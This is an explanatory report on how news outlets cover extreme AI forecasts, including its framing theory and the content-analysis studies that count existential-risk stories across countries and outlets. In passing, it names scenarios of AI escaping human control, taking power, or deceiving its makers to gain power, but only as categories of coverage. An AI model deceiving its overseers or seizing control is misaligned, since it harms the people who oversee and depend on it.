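# How news coverage turns extreme AI forecasts into familiar near-term concerns

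## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some researchers and company leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) forecast that AI will far exceed human abilities and may then escape human control, take power or cause human extinction. Journalists report on these people, and also on layoffs, biased software, faked videos and the share prices of AI companies. Some critics say the press turns the forecasts into stories about these more immediate concerns, so that a warning about extinction reaches the public as a story about jobs. Others say the press exaggerates doom. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) heard a version of this second criticism from the 25 scholars they interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*.

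An invented example illustrates the first charge. Suppose the head of an AI company tells an interviewer that AI will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work within ten years, and that there is a one-in-ten chance such systems will escape human control and kill everyone. One newspaper runs the headline "AI chief sees one-in-ten chance of human extinction". Another runs "AI chief warns office workers: your job could go within ten years". The jobs headline isn't exactly false, since AI that does nearly all intellectual work better than people would presumably take many office jobs. But someone who read only that headline would not learn that the AI chief had also warned of human extinction.

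### The basic terms

The AI chief's statement is an extreme forecast, meaning a prediction that AI will far exceed human abilities and may escape human control, take power or cause extinction. A near-term concern is a harm already present or expected soon, such as job loss, biased decisions, deepfakes or a fall in AI shares. The two differ in kind and timing, but near-term concerns can also be very large. A prediction that half of all office jobs will vanish in four years, though alarming, is about a near-term concern.

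Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. By this definition, a world where people live comfortably under machines that they can never again overrule would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Researchers who count articles by searching for the word "extinction" would miss stories about such a world.

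The scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed made much the same distinction between two kinds of negative AI story. They called some "existentially spectacular", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over, and others "individually threatening", in which AI puts people's livelihoods and safety at risk.

A frame is the angle a story takes. In the standard account, *Framing* (1993), the political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). He wrote that a frame can contain up to four elements: a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American foreign news, the problems were civil wars, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was condemnation of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was US support for the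 other side.

Applying the same four steps to the two invented headlines quickly shows how they differ. In the extinction story, the problem is a machine that nobody can control, the cause is the companies building it, and the obvious remedies are slowing, regulating or stopping development. In the jobs story, the problem is unemployment, the cause is employers who automate, and the remedies are retraining and benefits, which would do nothing about an uncontrollable machine.

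Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72 percent of subjects chose a programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Those two descriptions are logically equivalent. The two AI headlines are not, because turning an extinction forecast into a jobs story removes information as well as changing the emphasis.

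Agenda setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which issues the public and politicians think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who first tested the idea in the United States in 1968, argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a news story and from its position. An editor who runs fifty stories on AI and jobs and one on extinction therefore signals to readers that jobs matter more, even if every story is accurate. Researchers later extended the theory from the prominence of whole issues to the prominence of their attributes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observed in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought the theory closer to framing. The extension fits AI well because coverage could push AI to the top of the public agenda while leaving most people thinking of it as an employment issue.

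### Where the word "domestication" comes from

Scholars have used "domestication" and ideas like it in at least three literatures, none of them originally about forecasts.

One relevant field is the study of foreign news. Taradai (2014) gives the usual history, in which Michael Gurevitch and colleagues brought the term "domestication" into research on news production in 1991. They used it to mean presenting distant events as relevant to a home audience and shaping those events to fit the culture and dominant ideology of the country of broadcast. *Domestication (of foreign news)*, from the European training project New Skills for the Next Generation of Journalists, lists techniques such as giving voice to domestic actors, referring to events at home and showing what the foreign event means for national interests. An election abroad can thus become a story about the home country's exporters.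 Francis Lee, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, adds that researchers can treat domestication as a variable, since its extent may differ between countries, news organisations and topics. Its extent can also vary in coverage of AI forecasts, where a jobs angle may take over a whole article or only its headline.

Another is research on how people take new devices into their homes. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) describes how the media scholar Roger Silverstone and his collaborators borrowed the metaphor of domestication from the taming of wild animals. They applied it to the way households acquire a technology, find a place for it, fit it into their routines and show it off to others. *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies* (Silverstone and Haddon, 1996) illustrates the idea with the radio. A 1924 receiver was a striking array of exposed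 wires, valves and controls. Manufacturers later put the set in a wooden cabinet that matched the furniture, without changing how the radio worked. The design historian Adrian Forty said this helped to make "the monstrous unreality of radio seem part of everyday life".

The idea of anchoring comes from social psychology. Serge Moscovici, who founded the theory of social representations, held that people understand a new thing by attaching it to a category they already have. He studied how psychoanalysis spread through French society. Catholic writers anchored it in the practice of confession, and in doing so accepted part of it but rejected its theory of sexuality. This resembles the charge against AI coverage, because the writers kept what fitted a familiar category and left out a central part of psychoanalysis.

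The Swedish media researcher Birgitta Höijer applied the theory to news about climate change. In *Social Representations Theory* (2011), Höijer proposed anchoring as a tool for media research, along with objectification, which means giving an abstract idea a concrete form. Höijer (2010) had earlier examined one series in a Swedish tabloid and one on public-service television. Both linked climate change to fear, hope, guilt, compassion and nostalgia. Höijer argued that this may increase public engagement with climate change but may also draw attention away from its abstract, long-term, statistical nature. An extreme AI forecast is also abstract and statistical, because it gives a probability for an event that has never happened.

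Applied to AI forecasts, domestication means reporting an extreme forecast in terms of a familiar near-term concern. This sense is closest to anchoring, but narrower. A reporter who compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear war is anchoring the forecast without domesticating it, because the comparison still presents AI as a threat to humanity. The motive is the same as in foreign-news research: to make something remote matter to the reporter's audience. This sense has little in common with the one in household research beyond the image of taming.

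### Five things that can happen to a forecast

Domestication is one of several fates open to the AI chief's warning once a journalist has heard it.

| Outcome | What the journalist does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct report | Gives the forecast as the speaker made it | "AI chief sees one-in-ten chance of human extinction" |
| Domestication | Retells it as a familiar near-term concern | "AI chief warns office workers: your job could go within ten years" |
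| Omission | Leaves it out | A profile of the AI chief that covers only the company's sales |
| Discounting | Presents it mainly as marketing, science fiction or the belief of a subculture | "Why AI bosses love to sell the apocalypse" |
| Amplification | Gives it more prominence or certainty than its evidence supports | "AI will wipe us out in ten years, says man who builds it" |

Real articles will be harder to classify than this. The hardest case is probably a speaker who makes both extreme and near-term predictions. If the AI chief talks for ten minutes about jobs and ten about extinction, and a business reporter accurately writes up only the part about jobs, the reporter has omitted the extreme forecast but hasn't domesticated it. Domesticating it would mean presenting the AI chief's alarm about extinction, or demand for regulation because of it, as being about jobs.

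"Discounting" is also a descriptive term, and journalists sometimes have good grounds for doing it, since company leaders do have products to sell. An article discounts a forecast when it discusses the speaker's motives or social circle instead of what the speaker predicted. An article that sets out the extinction forecast in full and then quotes experts who think it baseless is a direct report that includes criticism.

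Amplification is harder to establish than the rest because a researcher has to judge how strong the evidence for the forecast is, and people disagree about that. But anyone can detect one form of it without making that judgment, by comparing an interview that says "a one-in-ten chance" with a headline that says "will".

### Why few extinction stories do not prove domestication

Suppose researchers in two countries each collect 100 articles about AI, and each find two that mention extinction. In the first country, experts made two extreme forecasts that year, and the newspapers reported both directly. The other 98 articles were about layoffs, chatbots in schools and a court case over a biased hiring tool, all of which had happened. In the second country, experts made 50 extreme forecasts. The newspapers reported two directly and turned the other 48 into stories about jobs. Counting the articles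 that mention extinction would not distinguish the two countries, even though domestication occurred only in the second.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ranked existential risks fifth of six risk categories by their prevalence in the news. This ranking alone cannot show whether coverage domesticates extreme forecasts by turning them into familiar concerns. Most stories about AI and employment did not start as forecasts of extinction. Domestication would produce a low count of stories about existential risk, but so would leaving the forecasts out, or editors judging present harms to be better supported.

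A high count would not rule out domestication either. An article can run under a headline about jobs, mention extinction once in its twelfth paragraph, and end with a call for retraining. Entman warned in 1993 that coders who add up positive and negative statements as though all were equally influential may misrepresent the messages that most of the audience picks up.

To show domestication, a researcher has to compare the original statement of a forecast with an article about it, checking whether the predicted harm, its likelihood and date, or the recommended response has changed. For example, if a forecaster warns of human extinction in an interview and the article reports a warning about unemployment instead, the forecast has been domesticated. A collection of paired statements and articles would also let researchers estimate how often this happens. A count of articles can't provide that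 rate because it leaves out the original forecasts.

### How a content analysis works

Counts still matter because they show how many stories of each kind news outlets offer people. Researchers get these counts through content analysis, in which they sort a defined set of texts into categories by written rules and count the texts in each.

The first step is to choose the articles. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used 3,098 articles from four outlets, selected because "AI", "A.I." or "artificial intelligence" appeared at least twice in the body text or once in the title or short description. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used a stricter rule. It required AI to be a central topic, with related content in the title or first paragraph, which left 208 articles from one year of three American newspapers. A looser rule lets in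 articles that mention AI only in passing. These will rarely mention extinction, so including them lowers the share of extinction stories.

Allaham and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They started with 1,218,058 online articles that matched at least one of 41 AI-related keywords between January 2022 and October 2024, then kept only those from national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, which left 163,314. Their software couldn't retrieve most of these because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. They ended up with the text of 42,853 articles, and subscription newspapers are probably under-represented among them.

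Prevalence is the share of articles in a sample that mention a given risk, and it depends on which articles go into the total. Of those 42,853 articles, 16,312 yielded at least one negative impact of AI. If 500 of those 16,312 articles mentioned extinction, the prevalence would be 1.2 percent of all the AI articles or 3.1 percent of the articles with a negative impact, and both figures would be accurate.

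The coding rules then tell the coders (the people who read and label the articles) what to record. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, including the benefits and costs of AI that an article mentioned and the people it cited. A study can measure only what its rules cover. Nguyen and Hekman built a dictionary of words for four data risks: surveillance, data bias, cyber-war or cyber-crime, and information disorder. The dictionary suited their question, but it has no entry for loss of human control. Vicsek and colleagues coded a cost the same way whether the article called it possible or certain, unless the article said it was unlikely, so their data cannot show whether coverage turned a possible cost into a certain one.

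Then the researchers check that the rules produce the same labels in different hands. Two or more coders label the same articles separately and compare. The obvious measure, the percentage of articles on which they agree, is "flawed in nearly all important respects" according to Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, for which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form

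$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when their labels bear no relation to the articles.

The correction matters most for rare things, and extinction stories may well be rare. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and mark those that mention extinction. Both mark the same two, and each also marks three that the other does not. They agree on 94 articles, but 92 of those are articles that neither marked. Only 10 of their 200 labels are "yes", so two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ just 9.5 percent of the time. The coders differed 6 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or only about 0.37.

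Hayes and Krippendorff call an alpha of 0.76 in their own worked example "a modest degree of reliability", and the three graduate students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored above 0.80. A high alpha shows that other coders could reproduce the labels, but they might all be making the same mistake. Coding for domestication would probably be harder than coding for a mention of jobs, because the coder has to judge whether a meaning has changed.

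Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 42,853 articles, too many to code by hand in a reasonable time. Researchers usually check such a model by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample and calculating precision and recall. Precision is the share of the articles the model flagged that it was right to flag. Recall is the share of the articles it should have flagged that it did flag.

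If 50 of 1,000 articles discuss extinction and a model flags 60, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40/60, or 67 percent, and its recall is 40/50, or 80 percent. It has missed 10 extinction stories and added 20 false ones, so a researcher who trusted it would report a prevalence of 6 percent instead of 5. The model still classified 970 of the 1,000 articles correctly. As with the coders, overall accuracy is misleadingly high because the category is rare.

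In the real study, one of the researchers labelled 300 articles by hand for whether they reported any impact of AI, good or bad. Against those labels, GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83, each averaged over the articles that reported an impact and those that didn't. The averaging matters because 77 percent of the sample reported an impact, so a model that flagged every article would have been right 77 percent of the time, but its average recall would have been only 0.5. The scores apply only to that broad question. They don't measure how well a language model can tell an existential risk from a societal one, or recognise when a forecast has turned into something else.

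## How much coverage extreme risks receive

Allaham and colleagues studied news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI, 7.24 percent mentioned an existential risk, meaning extinction or a related danger, and half mentioned a societal risk, such as job losses or deepfakes of politicians.

### The 27-country count

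GPT-4o, which did most of the coding, summarised each harm in an article in one sentence, producing 47,731 sentences. It then gave each sentence one of 32 labels, which the researchers merged into 12 broad categories of risk. They analysed only the six categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the examples that humans had marked, and counted the articles with at least one sentence in each. Many articles reported several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

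| Risk category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, financial instability, election disinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, hate speech, advice on building weapons |
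| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, collapse of civilisation, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use, mining for hardware |

Familiar near-term concerns received much more coverage than existential risks. Economic risks alone, which the researchers counted as part of the societal category, appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles, three and a half times as many as existential risks. Discrimination appeared in 13.0 percent. But existential risks appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental risks, even though AI's energy use was already measurable and human extinction was only a forecast. So how concrete a harm was does not by itself explain how much coverage it received.

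Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press was more concerned with harms already happening than with what public figures said about superintelligence. They also saw little sign that it had given in to talk of doomsday. This seems right about the volume of coverage, and it counts against the strongest version of the charge that the press exaggerates doom, since a reader of these outlets would have seen far more stories about jobs than about extinction. It doesn't show that the press gave extinction the right amount of space, because whether 7 percent is too little or too much depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it might come.

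The ranking (fifth of six) is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which categories the researchers kept. In a count of sentences across all 12 categories, existential risks came ninth, behind factual errors by chatbots and poor user experience, among others. But this longer ranking is rough, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising some of the categories the researchers dropped.

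### What to divide by

The 7.24 percent corresponds to about 1,181 articles. These make up 3.6 percent of the 32,439 articles that reported any impact of AI, good or bad, and 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles whose text the researchers collected. People can therefore make coverage of extinction look more or less common by choosing which percentage to quote.

The 7.24 percent figure is the better measure of how often extinction comes up when journalists write about the harms of AI. For its share of all AI coverage, 2.8 percent is closer but probably a little low. The researchers' 41 search terms included "virtual reality", "weapons system" and "driverless car", so some of the 42,853 articles presumably had little to do with the kind of AI that people make extreme forecasts about.

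Mentions of existential risk can also be estimated as a share of all news. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, the media researcher Simon searched an archive of more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10 percent of their stories between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI. If 2.8 percent of those AI stories had mentioned an existential risk, that would be about 3 in every 1,000 news stories. This is a rough guess, because the two percentages come from different outlets and years.

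The share is smaller when counted by sentence instead of by article. GPT-4o labelled 1,647 of the 47,731 harm sentences as existential, or 3.5 percent, an average of 1.4 for each article that mentioned existential risk. Because one passing mention is enough for an article to count, the 7.24 percent of harm articles that mentioned existential risk is roughly an upper limit on the share that were mainly about it, provided that the classifier did not miss many mentions.

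### How reliable the 7 percent is

Paywalls and dead links kept about three quarters of the articles out of the sample, which could have biased the result in either direction. Subscription newspapers may publish more long interviews with AI researchers, which would raise the share of stories about existential risk, or more business news, which would lower it.

The sample is also entirely in English, so "Global" in the title means English-language news from many places. American outlets supplied 43 percent of the articles, and none came from Latin America. The 1,560 articles from Japan came from English-language outlets and may be a poor guide to what most Japanese people read.

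Then there is the classifier. Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harm sentences by hand, with almost perfect agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97), and compared GPT-4o's labels with theirs. GPT-4o's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, averaged a poor 0.60 across all the categories.

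GPT-4o was much better, however, at identifying existential risks. Precision was 0.75 and recall 0.95, for an F1 of 0.84, the second-best result of any category. The hand-labelled sample contained 38 existential sentences. GPT-4o found 36 of them and wrongly added about 12 others. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout, the true figure would be about 5.7 percent instead of 7.24 percent, but 38 examples are too few for a precise correction. Existential risks also made up 3.6 percent of the hand-labelled sentences, almost exactly the share that GPT-4o found in the whole collection. The 7.24 percent figure is probably accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

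The labelling prompt that Allaham and colleagues print also contains a mistake. It defines "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, which is the definition for ethical risks. A separate list has the correct definition, which is about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. If they used the prompt as printed, GPT-4o must have relied mostly on the category's name, and judging by its recall it did well. The mistake could account for some of the false positives.

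The earlier filtering may also have lost some extreme forecasts. The researchers told GPT-4o to look for effects of "an AI system (i.e., model or application)", and a warning about a superintelligence that nobody has built yet doesn't fit that description well. The earlier test on 300 articles can't show whether the filter missed articles about future systems more often than other articles.

### Categories that mix chatbot errors with extinction

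The same team's next study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), had a much more accurate classifier but is less useful for counting extreme forecasts. It covered the same months in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The final set contained 12,385 articles that reported a negative impact. GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its average F1 was 0.90 on 300 harms labelled by hand.

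One of the seven domains is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Across the six countries, 2,366 articles, or 19 percent of those on AI harms, mentioned a harm in this domain. Israel had the highest share, 21.4 percent, and Australia the lowest, 14.4 percent. Because the domain also includes failures and limitations, the share of articles about dangerous, uncontrollable AI may be much smaller than 19 percent.

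The number of articles in this domain doesn't show how much coverage is about extinction, because the domain is too broad. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, but also AI that performs unreliably, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. A story about a chatbot that invents court cases falls in the same domain as a story about an AI that deceives its makers to gain power. GPT-4o's F1 for this domain was 1.00, but even a classifier that assigns every article to the right domain can't show what share of the domain's articles are about extinction.

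The 27-country count found existential risks in 6.7 percent of North American articles on AI's harms. In the six-country study, 20.1 percent of the American articles fell into the safety domain. As a rough estimate, if 6.7 percent of all the American articles in that study also covered existential risks, at least two thirds of the American safety stories were about something else.

Extreme forecasts can also fall under other domains. A report that companies are racing to build AI and may release unsafe systems belongs under "socioeconomic and environmental harms", with job losses and the carbon footprint of data centres. The use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction belongs under malicious actors, with malware. AI that takes over decisions and reduces human control belongs under human-computer interaction, with emotional dependence on chatbots. GPT-4o had to choose one domain for each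 harm, so it could correctly have put a warning about an uncontrolled race to superintelligence in the same domain as stories about unemployment. The forecast would then have looked like a near-term concern because of the codebook's categories, not because of how the journalist reported it.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), a study of the *Wall Street Journal*, shows how completely a subject can disappear in this way. Shen started with the 387,051 articles the newspaper published between 2016 and 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one AI term and one risk term. A statistical model grouped words that tended to occur together into 18 topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic and discarded four topics in which fewer than five of those articles discussed a harm from AI. Shen then compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with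 the definitions in the MIT catalogue, using a method that sets weak matches to zero.

AI system safety received a weight of zero in every topic, even though Shen's examples of relevant articles include one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Either there were too few articles like this to form a topic that matched the definition, or their vocabulary was too similar to that of other stories.

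Discrimination also got a zero, so the zero for extinction isn't evidence that the *Wall Street Journal* neglected extinction in particular. Some of the remaining labels are also odd. For example, the peaks in what Shen calls the misinformation factor came mainly from news about AI policy, including the EU's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen wanted to know whether exposure to AI-risk news affects stock returns, and broad topics may be good enough for that, but anyone who used the results to measure what the newspaper wrote about extinction would be badly misled.

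### Left-biased and right-biased outlets

Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-biased ones. In the 27-country count, which used bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, the shares were 9.1 and 6.8 percent. The highest figure comes from Oceania, where 23.1 percent of articles on AI harms in right-biased outlets mentioned an existential risk, but this is almost certainly due to chance in a small sample. The researchers say the region's sample contains little from such outlets, and their percentages would fit a group of 13 articles, three of which mentioned one.

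The six-country study found that, within the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations, left-biased American outlets concentrated on what AI systems do badly. One article, for instance, described ChatGPT as lacking a moral compass and relying on crude guardrails that are easy to break. Right-biased outlets concentrated on what AI might become able to do, including wiping out humankind or taking control of civilisation from people. Two groups of outlets could therefore have similar totals for AI safety while their readers learned about quite different dangers.

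Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but don't count how many articles fit it. The difference may also have less to do with politics than with the type of journalism, because the two groups contain different kinds of publication. More than a third of the left-biased articles came from Mashable, which writes a lot about consumer technology and so is likely to report on faulty chatbots. The right-biased group made up only about 6 percent of the American articles, and much of it came from political commentary sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters.

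Like the safety domain, the discrimination domain groups together different concerns, and here the differences are more obvious. Right-biased outlets reported discrimination harms in 36.1 percent of their articles and left-biased outlets in 24.9 percent. The examples from right-biased outlets include complaints that ChatGPT is skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Those from left-biased outlets include mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. Without reading the articles, we can't tell from these percentages whether conservative media worried more about the same harms.

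### Cautionary stories in four regions

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined what lesson each news story teaches rather than listing harms. They took articles published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. They used the commercial database Factiva, which gave them access to subscription newspapers that are probably underrepresented in the 27-country sample.

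A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles. GPT-4o named three central topics for each, and the researchers kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. For comparison, they also sampled 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote a one-sentence moral for each of these 12,924 articles, reduced that moral to a few keywords, and rated the tone as positive, neutral or negative.

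North American stories about AI stood out for morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. Stories from the other regions more often had morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation. To measure the difference, the researchers counted an article as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness" and "responsibility". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary by this measure than articles from elsewhere.

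Much of this gap seems to come from the more negative tone of North American news in general. The researchers estimated that 33.1 percent of North American AI stories were negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. Among the comparison articles, the North American share was even higher, at 40.8 percent. When the researchers adjusted for tone, in effect comparing stories of the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

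North American newspapers were less negative in their articles about AI than in the comparison articles. This seems to count against the view that journalists single out AI for alarm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a story that warns about AI will usually be negative for that reason, so adjusting for tone removes part of the caution that the researchers set out to measure. Second, both versions of the tone question that Piper and Pearman print are about how the story represents AI. That question is odd for an article that mentions AI once in passing, or that the search picked up because of Air India. If the models answered the same question for the comparison articles, their ratings may not measure how negative the news is in general.

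The study doesn't show how often the press reports extreme forecasts, because its list of cautionary keywords has no entry for extinction or loss of control. A story about human extinction would count as cautionary if it mentioned "risk" or "safety", just as a story about a biased hiring tool would if it mentioned "fairness". Lessons about exploitation, greed and bias apply more naturally to how companies and their products behave now than to a future superintelligence. This is weak evidence that much of North America's caution concerned near-term problems.

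### Changes over time

Each of these studies except Shen's combines the data from its whole period into one set of figures. The 7.24 percent is an average over 34 months that began before ChatGPT's release and included the burst of open letters and warnings in 2023. The share may have been far higher in some months and close to zero in others.

Longer data series exist, but they measure other things. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in a 2017 study. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), they found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. This concern was therefore rising in at least one major newspaper well before chatbots became popular.

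Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, rising fastest after 2022. This measure includes articles that aren't about AI risk, such as a company profile that mentions machine learning in one paragraph and the danger of a recession in another. As more business stories mention AI, more will also contain a risk term by coincidence.

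The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks media reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share is rising or falling. This kind of database is useful for tracking near-term concerns but poorly suited to finding extreme forecasts, because a researcher's prediction of extinction in an interview is not an incident.

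Without a monthly count of existential-risk stories, claims about the trend rest on impressions. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on from the extinction warnings of a few years earlier and started using AI for work, school and birthday parties. This may be true, but the claim comes without figures. It is also ambiguous, because the number of extinction stories can rise while their share of AI coverage falls. If newspapers published 30 such stories out of 1,000 about AI in one year and 60 out of 4,000 in a later year, the number would double while the share fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. People could then sincerely believe either that the subject had faded or that it was everywhere.

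Half a year later, the subject returned to the headlines in what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic over researchers' estimates of the risk. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an article count covering September to November, so it is not known how much these headlines raised extinction's share of AI coverage. Piper and Pearman's paper came out in October 2026, but the newest article in it is more than two years old.

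## How newspapers have framed AI and its future

Researchers who study hundreds of articles instead of tens of thousands can record more about each one, such as whether it concerns the present or the future, whether it emphasizes benefits or drawbacks, and whom the journalist quoted. But this work is slow, and AI news changes quickly. The samples in the four main studies of full articles all end before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the newest of the other samples ends in July 2024.

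### Business, robots and biased data, 2009 to 2021

American newspapers in the 2010s covered AI most often as business news. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy was the main topic in about 35 percent of them, science and technology in 24 percent, and politics in 12 percent. Nearly two thirds cited someone from a company. About 330 of the articles come from 2016 or later, so the sample mostly reflects the last years of that period. The researchers drew the sample from a larger set of articles, well over half of which appeared in the *New York Times*.

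Just under half of the sample mentioned a risk, most often AI's technical shortcomings, job losses or privacy. The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed each risk, on a three-point scale. Job losses, privacy and shortcomings all scored higher on average than any of the benefits. The threat to human existence and the fear of a "runaway train" scored low, so readers of these newspapers got less detail about how AI might end humanity than about how it might take someone's job.

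Journalists may have cut the details of the extinction forecasts, or the forecasters may never have given any. Chuan and colleagues didn't compare the articles with the original statements, so their scores can't show which happened. Journalists could be vague about nearer problems too. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018, but most of these articles only raised general questions in the title, introduction or conclusion.

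The researchers also distinguished episodic articles, which report a particular event or example, from thematic ones, which discuss AI in a broader context. Some 61 percent were episodic and 27 percent thematic, with the rest mixed. A product launch makes an obvious episodic story. A forecast about the coming decades doesn't, unless somebody famous makes it or a group signs a letter about it. Threats were the main topic of only 34 articles, and these were more likely to be thematic. (Some of the 34 may concern threats well short of extinction.)

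Nguyen and Hekman covered a similar period, January 2010 to May 2021, but added the *Guardian* and two technology publications, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, to the *New York Times*. Their software sorted 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and the researchers named each group and called it a frame. The groups are closer to topics than frames. One has "car", "driving" and "driverless" among its top words, which show what the articles were about but not what they presented as the problem or the remedy. The largest group, "Robots in Culture", contains 691 articles and has "fiction", "book" and "novel" among its top words. The software could easily have put an article about a machine that outsmarts humanity in that group. "Automation of Labour" contains 93 articles, or 3 percent.

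Data bias was the most common of the four risks that Nguyen and Hekman searched for. It came up in 931 articles (30 percent), ahead of surveillance in 756 and cyber-crime or cyber-war in 621. The list didn't include job losses or loss of control, so these counts don't show that bias was the press's main worry about AI. The figure for bias may also be somewhat too high, because the dictionary counted the word "discrimination", which military lawyers also use for telling soldiers from civilians. That may explain why bias came up in 55 percent of the articles about AI weapons, a larger share than for healthcare or employment. However, human coders who checked 210 articles mostly agreed with the software.

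Articles about AI in use mentioned these risks more often than articles about its development. Bias came up in 69 percent of articles on governance but only 11 percent of those on new AI technology. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the downsides of a technology may seem too distant until companies turn it into products. If journalists do think this way, they are especially unlikely to cover extreme forecasts, because superintelligence is not yet a product whose faults they can report.

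### The year before ChatGPT

AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* peaked in 2019 and then declined until ChatGPT revived it. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published during this decline, between July 2021 and June 2022. Their study came out in 2026, but it doesn't describe recent coverage because every article in it predates ChatGPT.

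Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Five articles were exclusively about the future, and four of them stressed benefits. Many of the others looked ahead briefly. About 41 percent of all the articles compared the present with the future, and most of these predicted that AI would get better in at least some respects.

The most common complaint about AI was that it didn't work very well, with some 53 percent of the articles mentioning its shortcomings. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent, bias or inequality in 25 percent, and surveillance or privacy in 20 percent. Only five articles, or 2 percent, mentioned massive job losses. A few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and 9 percent fell into a broader category of unforeseen risks and runaway technology.

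The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent. Articles that did use them tended to discount them, criticising them as unrealistic and as a source of hype. In June 2022, for example, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, argued in a *Washington Post* opinion piece that engineers should build useful models instead of claiming to create "über-intelligence", and urged the media not to be dazzled. Two days earlier, a columnist in the same newspaper had written that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues found very few such warnings, even in the *Washington Post*.

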